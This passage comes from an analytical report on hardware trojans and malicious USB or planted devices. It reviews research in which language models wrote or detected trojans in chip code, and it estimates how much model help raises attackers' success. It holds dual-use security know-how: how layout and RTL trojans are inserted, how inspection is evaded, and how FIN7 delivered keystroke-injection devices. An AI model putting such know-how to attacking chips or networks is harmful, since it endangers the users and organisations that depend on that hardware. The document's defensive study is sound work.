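The next two teams took the position of someone at a chip factory, who receives a finished layout file and never sees the RTL code. In *A2: Analog Malicious Hardware* (2016), Yang and colleagues at the University of Michigan set out to show that such a person could add a trojan much smaller than earlier ones. They had the layout of an open-source processor and could have it manufactured. In the finished chip, an ordinary program could gain privileges reserved for the operating system. Other researchers have since designed defences specifically against this trojan, including *T-TER* (2019).

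Perez and Pagliarini (2022), of Tallinn University of Technology, designed a trojan to leak encryption keys from a chip whose layout was already final. They had chips made in a 65-nanometre process, and the trojans worked. Earlier research had mostly assumed that an attacker would edit the layout by hand, according to *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* (Knechtel, Eslami and colleagues, 2025). By 2022, however, existing design software could do much of that work.

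Both teams chose the circuit, held its files and ordered the chips themselves, so they controlled everything a real attacker would have to obtain. Their results prove that a trojan can work in silicon, but not that a dishonest factory engineer could insert one unnoticed into someone else's order. Knechtel and colleagues say this is still difficult to prove because factories work to tight schedules and check their work rigorously.

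### A contest between attackers and defenders

The best public evidence on the skill and time such an attack requires comes from a contest that Knechtel and colleagues describe. Four teams, with a total of 23 chip designers, tried to protect the layouts of six cryptographic circuits of about 10,000 to 264,000 logic cells each. Three experts in hardware security and chip design then tried to insert trojans into the layouts. The defenders spent an estimated 3,240 hours in total and the attackers an estimated 1,080, which is about nine working weeks per attacker. Both sides used commercial design tools and a 7-nanometre process. The organizers judged the layout files and did not have chips made.

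The attackers received the full layouts, the manufacturing rules, the timing limits and a list of the storage cells that held sensitive data such as encryption keys. The contest organizers wanted to spare them from working out some of this from the layout, as a real attacker might have to. The attackers prepared 36 trojans, which leaked data, caused errors or wasted power.

The defenders mostly tried to minimize free space in the layout, since an added circuit needs room. This was hard to do without spoiling the chip. Of their 497 submissions, 250 were invalid, mainly because they failed extra checks that the organizers had written to catch trivial defences. No team eliminated all the free space in any circuit.

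With their most aggressive method, the attackers inserted every trojan into every protected layout, but only a few of the resulting layouts were free of both timing errors and violations of the manufacturing rules. Across all their methods, most attempts either failed outright or produced a layout that broke those rules. A chip made from a faulty layout may not work, and a batch of broken chips would draw attention.

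In one of the few clean successes, the attackers added a data-leaking trojan without breaking any manufacturing rules, even though the winning defenders had closed every gap that the organizers' measure counted as exploitable. This result contradicts earlier papers, which had suggested that a sufficiently full layout leaves no room for a trojan.

It isn't clear whether the contest was easier or harder than a real attack. The attackers knew where the sensitive data was, and their trojans didn't have to escape post-manufacture tests, which Knechtel and colleagues think might have exposed some of them. But the rules banned the spare and filler cells that ordinary chips contain and that earlier attackers had relied on.

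Judging by the contest, people who already have a factory's access and years of training have a fairly high chance of at least some success without a language model. A model might save them part of the 1,080 hours, but how much is unknown because all seven projects in which models wrote trojans used HDL code rather than finished layouts.

### Comparing a chip with its layout

A customer can't find a factory trojan by simulating the design, because the trojan isn't in the design. Tests of finished chips are designed to find manufacturing defects and are unlikely to trigger a hidden function that rarely activates. Some methods compare a suspect chip's behaviour with that of a "golden" chip known to be clean, but a customer who distrusts the factory has no reason to trust any chip from it. In newer manufacturing processes, ordinary variation between chips also makes the small differences caused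 by a trojan harder to detect.

The most direct alternative is to photograph the chip's circuitry and compare it with the layout the customer sent. *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Kison and colleagues, 2023) tested this on chips from four manufacturing generations. The researchers couldn't alter the finished chips, so one group changed the design files instead. It added or replaced ten logic cells at random positions in each layout, so that the factory appeared to have departed from the design in 40 places in total.

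A second group then searched for the differences without knowing where they were. It ground and etched away the back of each chip, took thousands of pictures of the lowest layer with an electron microscope, and had software compare the pictures with the layout cell by cell. Puschner and colleagues give these results:

| Manufacturing generation | Changes found | False alarms | Imaging and computing time |
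|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nanometres | 10 of 10 | 136 | about 36 hours |
| 65 nanometres | 10 of 10 | 6 | about 26 hours |
| 40 nanometres | 10 of 10 | 15 | about 58 hours |
| 28 nanometres | 7 of 10 | 360 | about 40 hours |

The second group found every added cell. The three misses were all on the smallest chip, in places where one type of cell had replaced another. The 517 false alarms are few for 3.4 million cells, about one in 6,600, but an expert still has to check each one. Dirt caused many of them. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* reports that one speck of dust or a hair can hide a whole row of cells on the 28-nanometre chip. The researchers expect a clean room, a microscope built for chips and better software to improve the results.

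Knechtel and colleagues list this study among the few that show trojans in fabricated chips, which is a little misleading because the chips contained no trojans and the changes had no particular function. A working trojan would probably involve more than one cell, and inspectors would need to notice only one. But an attacker would choose the changes deliberately rather than place them at random, as the first group did. The false alarms and misses on the 28-nanometre chip suggest that inspection would be harder on the layout contest's 7-nanometre process, which is several generations newer than the smallest process in this study.

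Imaging time depends on the chip's size. The group inspected areas of only about 1 to 2 square millimetres each. At the rate for the 28-nanometre chip, one microscope would need about five months of continuous imaging to cover 100 square millimetres. Puschner and colleagues still consider the method suitable for large chips, and faster equipment exists. In a 2023 talk on the work, Puschner and Becker add that the method requires an advanced laboratory and qualified experts. A method by the engineer Andrew Huang can image the silicon of a chip still in its package, but Halfacree notes in *Researchers Spot Silicon-Level Hardware Trojans in Chips* that it can't make out single cells.

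Grinding away the back of a chip also ruins it, so a company can inspect only samples and has to assume that the chips it sells match them.

The comparison finds differences between the chip and the layout, so it works only if the layout is clean, as Puschner and colleagues assume. If a dishonest employee or supplier puts a trojan into the RTL code, the layout will contain it, the factory will manufacture it, and the pictures will match the layout. The trojans that language models have written are of this kind, so chip inspection offers almost no protection against them, and defenders have to find them in the code.

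### Models that look for trojans in code

Defenders can also use language models to read RTL code. *TrojanWhisper* (Faruque, Jamieson and colleagues, 2024) reported an early test on 14 trojaned circuits, which the same group's insertion tool, GHOST, had made from three small designs. Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 each found all 14 trojans. Llama 3.1 also raised four false alarms, while the other two raised none.

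The models might have recognized familiar code or revealing names, so the researchers renamed the variables, added redundant logic and rearranged the code without changing what it did. Gemini still found all 14. GPT-4o found 12 with no false alarms, and Llama found 12 with six false alarms. None of the models was good at locating the payload, the harmful part of the code. After the rewriting, only 20 to 33 percent of the lines they marked as payload belonged to it.

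GPT-4o checked a circuit in about six seconds, for less than a cent. But the test set included no clean circuits, so a model that answered "trojan" every time would also have found all 14. The false alarms were extra trojans that a model reported in a circuit that already had one, so they don't show how often it would report a trojan in a clean circuit.

Xiao and colleagues tested TrojanLoC, the system for which they had GPT-4.1 write more than 17,000 trojans, on a much larger scale. A model trained on RTL code converts each module into a list of numbers, and a separate program learns from labelled examples which lists indicate trojans. The researchers held back 4,407 modules for testing, about a fifth of them clean, and removed comments and names that would have revealed the trojans. The best versions found about 99 percent of the trojans. The published scores imply that one of these versions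 wrongly flagged about 4 percent of the clean modules, though because of rounding the true figure could be anywhere from 2 to 6 percent.

GPT-4o, with no special training, found 94 percent of the trojans with about the same rate of false alarms. So either GPT-4o was already a good detector or the trojans were easy to spot. The test may also have favoured TrojanLoC. The paper doesn't say whether each clean design and its four trojaned versions were kept together when the data was split into training and test sets. If the split was random, almost every test module had a closely related version in the training data.

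An older detector, TrojanSAINT, was 80 percent accurate on the modules it could process. A program that flagged every module would have scored about the same, since about 80 percent of the whole test set contained trojans.

PEARL (2025), from the University of Missouri, uses general models to check Verilog code for trojans, given at most a few examples and no clean version for comparison. The tests used Trust-Hub and an old set of standard circuits. GPT-3.5 Turbo reached up to 97 percent accuracy and DeepSeek-V2 about 91 percent, according to TechRadar's *AI can detect malicious chip vulnerabilities with a 97% success rate*. The article wrongly treats the 97 percent as a detection rate. Accuracy also counts clean circuits correctly passed, so the rates of missed trojans and false alarms can't be worked out from it. Trust-Hub has been public for years, so its trojans may have been in the models'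 training data.

The newest of these systems is a chat assistant for engineers who check chips for security flaws. In *VeriChat*, Saha, Hasan and colleagues (2026) tested it on one encryption component that contained one trojan. The assistant, which ran on GPT-4o and GPT-5, noticed storage cells that the component didn't need, showed in simulation that the key leaked, and confirmed the leak with a formal check on the third attempt. This is a useful demonstration of a model working with real tools, but some of the circuit's internal signals had "trojan" in their names. The paper's headline figure of 87.73 percent is the share of factual claims that were correct in the assistant's answers to 40 questions about hardware security, not a detection rate.

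| System | Test set | Trojans found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrojanWhisper with Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14 rewritten circuits, none clean | 14 | 0 |
| TrojanWhisper with GPT-4o | Same | 12 | 0 |
| TrojanWhisper with Llama 3.1 | Same | 12 | 6 |
| TrojanLoC | 4,407 modules, about 880 clean | About 99% | About 4% of clean modules |
| PEARL | Trust-Hub and standard circuits | Up to 97% accuracy | Included in the accuracy |
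| VeriChat | One circuit | 1 | Not tested |

### Why a good score can mean little in practice

In TrojanLoC's test, four modules in five contained a trojan. In a real company, perhaps none do, and this changes what an alarm means. The chance that a flagged module really contains a trojan is

P(trojan | alarm) = ph / (ph + (1 − p)f)

where p is the share of modules with a trojan, h is the share of trojans that the detector finds and f is the share of clean modules that it wrongly flags. With p at 80 percent, h at 99 percent and f at 4 percent, the answer is 99 percent, close to the precision that Xiao and colleagues report. Now suppose that one module in 10,000 contains a trojan. The same detector raises about 400 false alarms for each trojan it finds, and the chance that any given alarm is real falls to about a quarter of one percent.

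The detector would still be useful, because 400 modules are easier to check than 10,000. But an engineer who has dismissed 300 false alarms may not look closely at the next one. TrojanLoC can reduce the work of checking by ranking the lines in a module. Xiao and colleagues report that the real trojan lines consistently appear in the top 3 to 5 percent.

### Whether defenders gain as much as attackers

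Nobody has measured this directly. Doing so would require an experiment in which attackers and defenders each worked both with and without a model, on designs neither side had seen.

TrojanWhisper comes closest to a direct contest between attackers and defenders, because models of about the same age wrote the trojans and looked for them. The defenders' best model found all 14 trojans, even after the rewriting. Defenders in that position can also check every new version of the code very cheaply.

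Fourteen trojans in three circuits are too few to settle the matter, however. Even if they were independent tests, detecting all 14 would be consistent with a true detection rate as low as 77 percent, and trojans that share a circuit and an author aren't really independent. GHOST's checks also didn't require the trojans to be hard for a person or a model to notice, so the result is little evidence of whether reviewers would catch a trojan that an attacker had tried harder to hide.

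Larger sets don't solve this if a model wrote them, because a model's trojans may share patterns that another model detects easily and that a careful human's work would lack. Hand-made sets aren't much better. The organizers of the layout contest had their attackers write new trojans partly because Krieg's review had cast doubt on Trust-Hub, which also has few trojans of the kind a factory could add.

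Models have probably helped defenders at least as much as attackers when a company buys small circuit blocks as source code, because a first check that once took an engineer hours of reading now takes seconds. This is much less clear for large designs, where false alarms accumulate and none of the four systems has a published test. A model that reads RTL code can't help against a trojan added at the factory. Models might eventually help to compare chip images with layouts, but the software in the 2023 study used conventional image processing.

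### Trojans in real products

There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a malicious circuit inside a chip that shipped in a commercial product. The US Department of Defense raised the threat publicly in 2005, and researchers have since published hundreds of trojans, all of which they made themselves.

The lack of confirmed trojans could mean that such attacks are very rare or that nobody finds them. It is only weak evidence that none exist, because thorough inspections are slow, expensive and seldom published. Puschner and colleagues undertook theirs partly because there were so few public case studies.

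Some claims remain disputed. Skorobogatov and Woods reported in 2012 that an FPGA used in military equipment had an undocumented means of access, which they called a backdoor. The manufacturer, Microsemi, denied having designed any feature that would bypass its customers' security. The two sides disagreed about the purpose of part of Microsemi's own design, and neither produced evidence that an outsider had altered the chip. A 2008 article by Adee in *IEEE Spectrum* reported speculation that a hidden "kill switch" had disabled Syrian radar during an Israeli air raid the year before. That case is even less certain, and nobody has confirmed it. Knechtel and colleagues cite both as discussions of potential weaknesses in military chips, and the evidence supports little more than that. The disputed reports of tiny chips added to server circuit boards are about implants, not trojans inside a chip.

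Accidental hardware flaws are much better documented than trojans. In 2018, researchers disclosed Meltdown and Spectre, flaws in the processors of most computers then in use that let a program read memory it should not have been able to access. The flaws came from techniques that manufacturers had adopted to make processors faster, and there is no evidence that anyone intended them. Someone who discovers such a flaw can get part of what a trojan would provide without access to the chip's design or the factory.

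## Malicious USB devices and planted hardware in real attacks

Attackers have used malicious USB devices and network implants in real attacks, but nobody has publicly confirmed an attack that used a trojan inside a commercial chip. In the best-documented cases, the attackers used hardware that anyone could buy and relied on their skill at deceiving people, getting into buildings and breaking into networks.

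### Why computers trust USB devices

USB appeared in 1996 as a replacement for many different connectors. When someone plugs in a device, the computer reads a description from it and then loads the software for that kind of device. One accessory can register as several kinds of device. A headset may register as two speakers, a microphone and also a keyboard, because its volume buttons send key presses.

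A computer normally has no independent way to check a USB device's description of itself. *SoK: “Plug & Pray” Today* (2018), a review of USB attacks and defences by Tian, Scaife and colleagues, calls this "trust by default" and finds it behind every class of attack it examined. The first USB specification doesn't contain the word "security". As late as 2014, the industry body responsible for the standard said that security was outside its scope and that consumers should use only devices from trusted sources. The review points out that consumers can't find out where a device really came from.

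At the Black Hat security conference in August 2014, Karsten Nohl and Jakob Lell of SRLabs showed how far an attacker could exploit this trust. A USB stick contains a small controller chip that runs its own firmware. According to their summary in Black Hat's *BadUSB* (2014), an attacker could reprogram that chip to make the stick pass for another type of device. They used the technique to take full control of a computer, and also demonstrated a self-copying USB virus that the defences of the time could not detect. SC Magazine's *Black Hat 2014* (2014) reported that SRLabs said there were "no effective defenses".

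Devices built to pose as keyboards were already on sale when BadUSB appeared. BadUSB was new because it turned an ordinary USB stick into such a device without any added parts. The researchers had to understand and rewrite firmware that the manufacturer had never meant outsiders to change, so firmware skill was a limit in this case. A language model that can explain unfamiliar code might help with that kind of work, but an attacker who only wants a device that poses as a keyboard can buy one instead.

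Tian and colleagues sort the attacks by the level at which they operate. Most levels don't require the attacker to build anything:

| Level | Example of an attack | Example of a defence |
|---|---|---|
| People | Leaving sticks for staff to find | Security training |
| Programs and files | Infected files on an ordinary stick | Antivirus software, safer default settings |
| Firmware and operating system | An accessory that poses as a keyboard | Rules on what each device may do |
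| Electrical signals | Eavesdropping on the connection | Encrypting the connection |

Stuxnet, the malicious software that allegedly attacked nuclear centrifuges, is among the best-known examples in the review. It took a great deal of software skill but didn't require an altered USB device, because it spread on ordinary USB storage.

A few designs do require real electronics work. One is a USB cable with a radio transmitter hidden in the plastic around its connector. Before 2018, and without today's language models, its makers adapted it from a device attributed to the US National Security Agency (NSA). Skilled outsiders may therefore already be able to build even a device associated with an intelligence agency.

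Tian and colleagues found no defence that covered every level. The most effective ones worked at several levels, and none of the research proposals had become common in commercial products. The industry's answer was a system that lets USB Type-C devices prove their identity. The researchers checked its design mathematically and found that the proof of identity was reliable only if the device's firmware was trustworthy, which BadUSB had called into question. The review is eight years old and current computers may be better protected, but criminals were still successfully exploiting the same trust in USB devices in the early 2020s.

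### Whether people plug in what they find

A malicious accessory does nothing until somebody connects it. Tischer, Durumeric and colleagues tested how often people do this in a large field experiment, published in 2016 as *Users Really Do Plug in USB Drives They Find*. During one week in April 2015, they left 297 USB sticks around a University of Illinois campus, in car parks, hallways, classrooms, common rooms and outdoors. Some sticks were unlabelled. Others had keys or a return address attached, or labels promising confidential material or exam solutions.

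The files on the sticks had names such as "resume" but were web pages. When someone opened one on a computer with an internet connection, it loaded an image from the researchers' server, which recorded that the file had been opened. The page then explained the study and offered a survey. The sticks ran no code on anyone's computer.

People took 290 of the sticks (98 percent) and opened files on 135 (45 percent). The first stick was in use within six minutes, and the median delay was 6.9 hours. Tischer and colleagues put the success rate between 45 and 98 percent, because someone could have plugged in a stick without opening a file. But by their own count, finders returned 36 sticks that had never been connected to a computer, out of 54 returned in total, which lowers the maximum to about 86 percent.

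The tempting labels made little difference. People opened files on 50 percent of the sticks marked as confidential or as exam solutions and on 45 percent of the unlabelled ones. The rate was 29 percent for sticks with a return address, perhaps because the finder could contact the owner directly, although that difference could be due to chance. Of the 62 people who gave valid answers to the survey, 68 percent said they wanted to return the stick and 18 percent said they were curious. But people may prefer to report the kinder motive. On the sticks with personal files, nearly half of the people whose choices the researchers analysed opened holiday photographs first, rather than a document likely to contain the owner's address.

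Other tests found very different rates. An industry group left 200 sticks in busy public places in four US cities, and people opened files on 17 percent. In a US Department of Homeland Security test described by Tian and colleagues, people plugged 60 percent of the sticks into government computers, and 90 percent of those with an official logo. This conflicts with the Illinois finding that appearance hardly matters, but employees who recognize a logo may respond to it differently than students respond to a label.

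The 45 percent figure is probably too low for a device that poses as a keyboard, since nobody has to open a file after plugging it in. It may be too high for an attack on a particular company, because a finder might take the stick home and use it there. The experiment measured only delivery. It used ordinary sticks from a reputable supplier, and its results don't depend on anyone's ability to design a circuit or write firmware.

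### Bought hardware and experienced intruders

FIN7, a criminal group that breaks into companies for money, mailed malicious USB devices to its targets. The FBI's *FIN7 Cyber Actors Target US Businesses Through USB Keystroke Injection Attacks* (2022) describes mailings that the bureau discovered in February 2020 and that continued until at least November 2021. Shops, restaurants and hotels received the devices in packages with teddy bears or gift cards. The group later targeted transport, insurance and defence companies. Some packages to these companies imitated letters from the US health department about COVID-19, and others imitated presents from Amazon.

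*The FIN7 Cyber Actors Targeting US Businesses through USB Keystroke Injection Attacks*, a UCLA notice about the earlier mailings, reports that FIN7 targeted the packages at employees in human resources, IT and senior management. The group sometimes used fraudulent emails or phone calls to press them to plug the device in.

Once connected, the device registered as a keyboard and entered commands that downloaded the group's malicious software. The intruders then moved through the company's network until they had administrator access, and installed ransomware, which makes a victim's files unusable until the victim pays.

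The FBI describes the device as a commercial product that was easy to find online, so FIN7 did not have to design a circuit and probably did little firmware work beyond setting up the product. The hard parts were getting an employee to use it and taking over the network afterwards, which the group already knew how to do. The FBI's warning does not include the number of packages sent or devices plugged in, so it provides no success rate. Two years of mailings suggest that FIN7 thought the method worthwhile, but the success rate could still have been low, because one large ransom could pay for many failures.

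These mailings took place before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, so a criminal group could obtain and use malicious USB devices without a modern chatbot. This is direct evidence for the baseline in the uplift formula.

In 2025, the security company Group-IB reported that an attack on a bank had begun with planted hardware. Someone had connected a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer popular with hobbyists, to the same network switch as one of the bank's cash machines. The intruders could control it remotely over its mobile data connection. They were trying to make the server that handles cash withdrawals approve fraudulent ones, but the bank's defenders disrupted the attack before the intruders reached that server.

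The small planted computer gave the intruders their initial access, but removing it did not end the intrusion because by then they had a second way in through the bank's mail server. The usual checks had missed the software that kept their access open, and investigators had to examine network traffic and the contents of computers' memory to find it.

The same group had been attacking banks since at least November 2017, according to Group-IB's *UNC2891* (2025), which covers several cases in Indonesia. It used custom malware and had expert knowledge of Unix, a family of operating systems common on banks' servers. In 2022, investigators found more than 30 compromised internal systems at one bank, with traces going back to 2017, but couldn't establish how the group had first got in. The group also recruited people through online advertisements and messaging apps to withdraw money with cloned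 cards, and guided them remotely.

Setting up a Raspberry Pi is a small job for people with those abilities. The difficult part of the hardware attack was reaching the switch in person and leaving the device there unnoticed. The general idea was not new, although Group-IB calls the tactic unprecedented. MITRE's catalogue of attackers' techniques has had an entry on hardware additions since 2018. A model might have helped a less experienced group configure the device, but that group would still have needed access to the bank and a way to turn a network connection into money.

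The role of hardware is less clear in a December 2025 case aboard the *Fantastic*, an Italian passenger ferry. Arab News' *France probes ‘foreign interference’ after malware found on ferry* (2025) reported that, according to Paris prosecutors, investigators had found malware on the ship in the French port of Sète that could let someone control its operating systems remotely. A Latvian crew member faced charges of acting for an unidentified foreign power, according to Associated Press' *France probes 'foreign interference' after remote control malware found on passenger ferry* (2025). Italian police then arrested a second Latvian suspect. The ferry's operator said it had discovered the malware itself and neutralized it "without consequences", according to The Maritime Executive's *Second Seafarer Arrested in Ferry Malware Case* (2025).

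Talia, citing *Le Parisien*, wrote that the two people French agents detained on board had a device carrying the malware. A man quoted by African Insider (2025) thought installing it would probably have required something like a USB stick and "complicity within the crew". These early accounts don't establish whether the device had any special electronics. If it was an ordinary stick holding malicious files, the case belongs with software attacks. Either way, the alleged plot relied on crew access that outsiders lack. The charges were still unproven when these reports appeared.

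Access also matters in "jackpotting", in which thieves make a cash machine pay out its money. In December 2025 the US Department of Justice announced charges against 54 people over a nationwide scheme that had caused millions of dollars in losses, according to ThaiCERT's *ATM Jackpotting Network Dismantled* (2025). Investigators linked the scheme to Tren de Aragua, a transnational criminal organization. Because the machines are already in place, thieves need a way into them and people to collect the cash more than they need a newly designed circuit. The number of defendants also suggests that much of the work is not engineering.

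### The disputed chips on server boards

The most famous report of planted hardware may be false. In October 2018, *Bloomberg Businessweek* reported that Chinese agents had put spy chips the size of a grain of rice on server circuit boards from Supermicro, a California company. The chips supposedly gave the agents a way into about 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon.

The companies denied it in unusually specific detail. Apple (2018) said it had never found malicious chips in any server, had never contacted the FBI about such an incident, and was not under a gag order. Apple's best guess was that the reporters had confused the story with an infected software driver it had found on one Supermicro server in a lab in 2016. Supermicro (2018) said it had never found such chips or heard of any from a customer, and quoted a similar denial by Amazon's head of cloud security. The US Department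 of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre both said they had "no reason to doubt" the companies, according to CyberScoop's *DHS, Apple push back on Bloomberg supply chain story*.

Bloomberg stood by its reporting, replying that six current and former senior officials contradicted the denials (Krebs on Security, 2018). In February 2021, it published a second article, which said that the first had captured only part of a longer series of events. Hackett (2021), in *Bloomberg's 'big hack' sequel only raises more questions*, notes that the new article gave more details of alleged US investigations into Supermicro but relied heavily on anonymous or second-hand sources. Bloomberg did not try to support its earlier claims about Apple and Amazon in the new article, but it had not retracted them either.

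Supermicro (2021) replied that an outside security firm had examined its products and found no malicious chips. It also quoted the NSA as saying it could not confirm that the incident ever occurred.

Public agencies in two countries backed the companies' denials, although the companies had a commercial interest in denying the story, and never finding a chip does not prove that there was none. The chips described in the story were physical objects that someone could have photographed or taken apart, yet, as Hackett pointed out, none had appeared in public more than two years later. Without a chip or a document, there is little reason to count this as a real case.

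Even if the story were true, it would be weak evidence about the effect of language models. The alleged attackers were state agents who could interfere with the manufacture of server boards. An organization with such access can also employ circuit designers, so a model would add little.

### What AI companies can see

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish accounts of how people have misused their models. These could include evidence about would-be attackers that bank investigators and the FBI don't have, because an AI company can examine the conversations, uploaded files and agents' actions on its own service. It might notice someone who states a malicious purpose, or who asks for help with a device over several weeks.

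The company generally doesn't know whether the user built the device, whether it worked, or whether anyone plugged it in. It also has no record of what people do with open models on their own computers.

Hardware requests are also hard to interpret. Someone who asks for firmware that makes a small board act as a keyboard may be building a keyboard, an aid for a disabled person or a malicious device, and the code could be much the same for all three. The text of a fraudulent email, by contrast, often reveals its purpose. Companies are therefore likely to miss a larger share of malicious hardware requests.

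A published case would show that someone tried to get a model's help with hardware, but not that they would have failed without it. A lack of published cases would be weak evidence that nobody had tried. Companies choose which incidents to publish, so even a careful count of their reports would not give the rate of misuse. Police who seize both a device and the suspect's chat records could learn much more by comparing the model's advice with what the suspect built.

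### How much a model can add to a finished product

In the FIN7 mailings and the attack on the bank, the intruders started with commercial hardware that already worked. The chance of success for an attack of this kind is roughly

P(success) = P(device works) × P(it gets connected) × P(the intrusion then succeeds)

where each probability assumes that the earlier steps went well. Suppose the device works 90 percent of the time, 45 percent of recipients connect it, and one in ten of the resulting intrusions succeeds. The overall chance is then about 4 percent. A model that made the device work every time would raise this to 4.5 percent, an uplift of less than half a percentage point.

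If the model instead doubled the success rate of the intrusion, the overall chance would rise to about 8 percent. That is nine times as much uplift, but it comes from help with hacking, which might benefit an attacker who started with a fraudulent email just as much. The 45 percent comes from an experiment and may not apply to packages sent to a company, and the other two figures are invented for the example. The comparison still holds for other values as long as the purchased device nearly always works.

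A model could also help with delivery, for instance by writing a convincing letter to go with the device. But FIN7 produced such letters without a model, and people in Illinois plugged in sticks that came with no message at all. A model would probably help more if the attacker writes poorly in the target's language. As with the hacking, that would be uplift in deception rather than in hardware design.

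Help with hardware design matters more when attackers can't buy a suitable device. Many criminals lack the skills to change the firmware of a particular accessory, as the BadUSB researchers did, or to fit new electronics into a cable. A model might let some of them try, but they would also need a reason to build a device instead of buying one, since a bought device was good enough for FIN7 to use against defence companies.

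Custom hardware may be more common than the public record shows. FIN7's packages reached the FBI because some recipients were suspicious of an unexpected gift, and the bank's investigators found a separate computer attached to a switch. People would be less likely to notice a well-made device inside an accessory they already used.

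## Which steps of an attack remain hard

Language models help an attacker most with reading and writing code. They help less with physical electronics, and there is little evidence that they help anyone get into a chip company's design process, a factory or a locked building. An attacker who already has that kind of access can therefore gain far more from a model than one who doesn't.

The evidence for the ratings below varies in quality. "Measured" means researchers tested models, or people using them, on something close to the step. "Inferred" means the evidence is indirect, such as prices or past attacks. Most measured ratings describe what models can do, not how much more an attacker can do with them than without them.

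| Step | Help from a model | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Reading and explaining code | Strong | Measured on public designs |
| Writing a small circuit or firmware | Strong | Measured |
| Testing and debugging | Partial | Measured |
| Building and repairing physical electronics | Partial | Measured in small studies |
| Obtaining a private design | Little so far | Inferred |
| Having a chip made | Little | Inferred |
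| Getting a change into a company's product | Little | Inferred |
| Delivering a device | Little | Inferred |
| Staying undetected | Unknown | No direct test |

### Code and tests

The best models now routinely write small circuits and ordinary firmware, and researchers have used them to put working trojans into public designs. Work by the company Verkor suggests that agents can also handle large codebases written by other people. Krishna and colleagues report that their agent had no particular difficulty with designs containing millions of lines of Verilog. The agent also fixed faults in a processor much more complicated than the one it had designed.

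*Design Conductor 2.0* describes a later test in which the agent added a feature to an existing open-source network switch. The instructions were considerably more detailed than those for new designs and specified where in the switch to add the circuits. The agent did most of the work, but whoever wrote the instructions had to understand the switch first. These accounts also come from the company that makes the agent. Verkor's researchers estimate that five to ten human experts would still have to guide the system to a chip fit for production, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI agent designs a complete RISC-V CPU from a 219-word spec sheet*.

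Agents can do serious testing if they have the equipment for it. In *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation*, one change to a processor looked like an improvement in a simulation that repeated a benchmark program ten times. In 8,000 repetitions on an FPGA board, the altered processor needed about 10 percent more clock cycles than the original. An agent rejected the change after two runs on the board, and another agent traced the slowdown to a predictor that had become stuck in one state. A long test of this kind took about 25 minutes on the FPGA, including the time to prepare the design, and nearly four hours in simulation.

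Those agents had the full source code, a board to run it on and a program whose correct output they knew, but the short simulation was still misleading. An attacker who can run only brief tests on an imitation of the target could easily miss a fault that appears later.

### Hands-on skill

Building a custom device takes soldering, measurement and fault-finding, which code benchmarks don't test. Soldering fixes a component to a board with melted metal, and a bad joint can look sound but lose contact when the board moves. To take a measurement, the builder has to connect the right instrument to the right point and know roughly what reading to expect. To find a fault, the builder has to think of possible causes and run tests that rule them out until one is left.

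Text conveys these skills poorly because they depend heavily on noticing details. An experienced builder may see at a glance that a wire is one hole away from where it should be. A model has only what the user types or photographs, and a beginner who doesn't know what to look for won't mention the misplaced wire.

*Chat Debugging* (Hu and Ash, 2026) analyses 17 chat logs from 2025, recorded during a laboratory exam for third-year engineering students at Oklahoma State University. Each student had 30 minutes to find and fix the fault in a circuit, and could ask to use a language model. The models often included the true cause among their first suggestions, but that wasn't always enough for the student to fix the circuit. One student was given four possible causes, the last of which was correct, but kept suspecting the connections and ran out of time.

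Almost all the models' factual errors came after they looked at photographs. ChatGPT 5.1 spent four and a half minutes on one picture and answered that a clip was attached to the wrong power rail. The clip was in the right place, but from the camera's angle it lay across the other rail. In another case, the circuit worked but the oscilloscope, which displays electrical signals, had the wrong settings. ChatGPT said it was "99% confident" that the student had used the wrong pins on a chip. A beginner who believed this might have taken apart a working circuit.

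The students had volunteered to use a model. Hu and Ash do not compare these students' results with those of classmates who worked without one. Newer models may read photographs better. An agent that controls the instruments directly would avoid some of these errors, though someone would still have to attach the probes.

The best measurement of uplift in hands-on work comes from biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on a set of tasks for eight weeks. All of them had the internet, and half also had the leading models of mid-2025. Only 5.2 percent of the people with models and 6.6 percent of those without completed the core sequence of tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

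The models may still have helped a little. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more people succeeded in the model group than in the other group. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimate that a model makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which fits the idea that people learn manual skills by watching.

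The effect was much smaller than test scores suggested. METR (2026), a research organization that evaluates AI, reports that by early 2025 OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities.

Electronics is probably easier to learn by trial and error than laboratory biology, because parts are cheap and a failed attempt may waste minutes rather than days. The firmware study, with only 15 participants, also found a large gain from a model-assisted workflow, so the biology result doesn't imply zero uplift for hardware. The biology result is still a good reason to doubt that a model that answers almost every question about electronics will make its user nearly as capable as an expert at the workbench.

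Only some attacks require the attacker to have hands-on skill. An attacker can add a trojan to RTL code without soldering anything, or buy a USB device that is already assembled.

### The price of tools and chips

Licences for commercial EDA tools can cost $10,000 or more per workstation per month, according to SemiWiki, a website about the chip industry. Open-source tools are free, and the Danish students and Hsu's agent both used them to produce complete layouts. Start-ups can get commercial tools at negotiated discounts through a publicly funded European platform, according to Linux Pro Magazine's *Changing the Chip Industry*. The price of software is therefore a barrier mainly to outsiders who want to work on the most advanced commercial designs, since employees of chip companies normally have the licences already.

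Manufacturing has become cheap for small chips in older processes. On a shared run, many customers put their designs on the same silicon wafer and split the cost of setting up the factory. At standard rates, the 2026 price list from Europractice, which arranges such runs, implies a minimum of about €5,500 for GlobalFoundries' open 180-nanometre process and €110,000 for its 12-nanometre process.

Hobbyists can pay much less. Tiny Tapeout (2025), which combines many small designs on one chip, charged €50 for the smallest space on one run, plus €100 for a test board and €25 for shipping. wafer.space offers 1,000 chips of a customer's own design from $7 each (Halfacree, *wafer.space Delivers 1,000 Chips of Your Own Design*).

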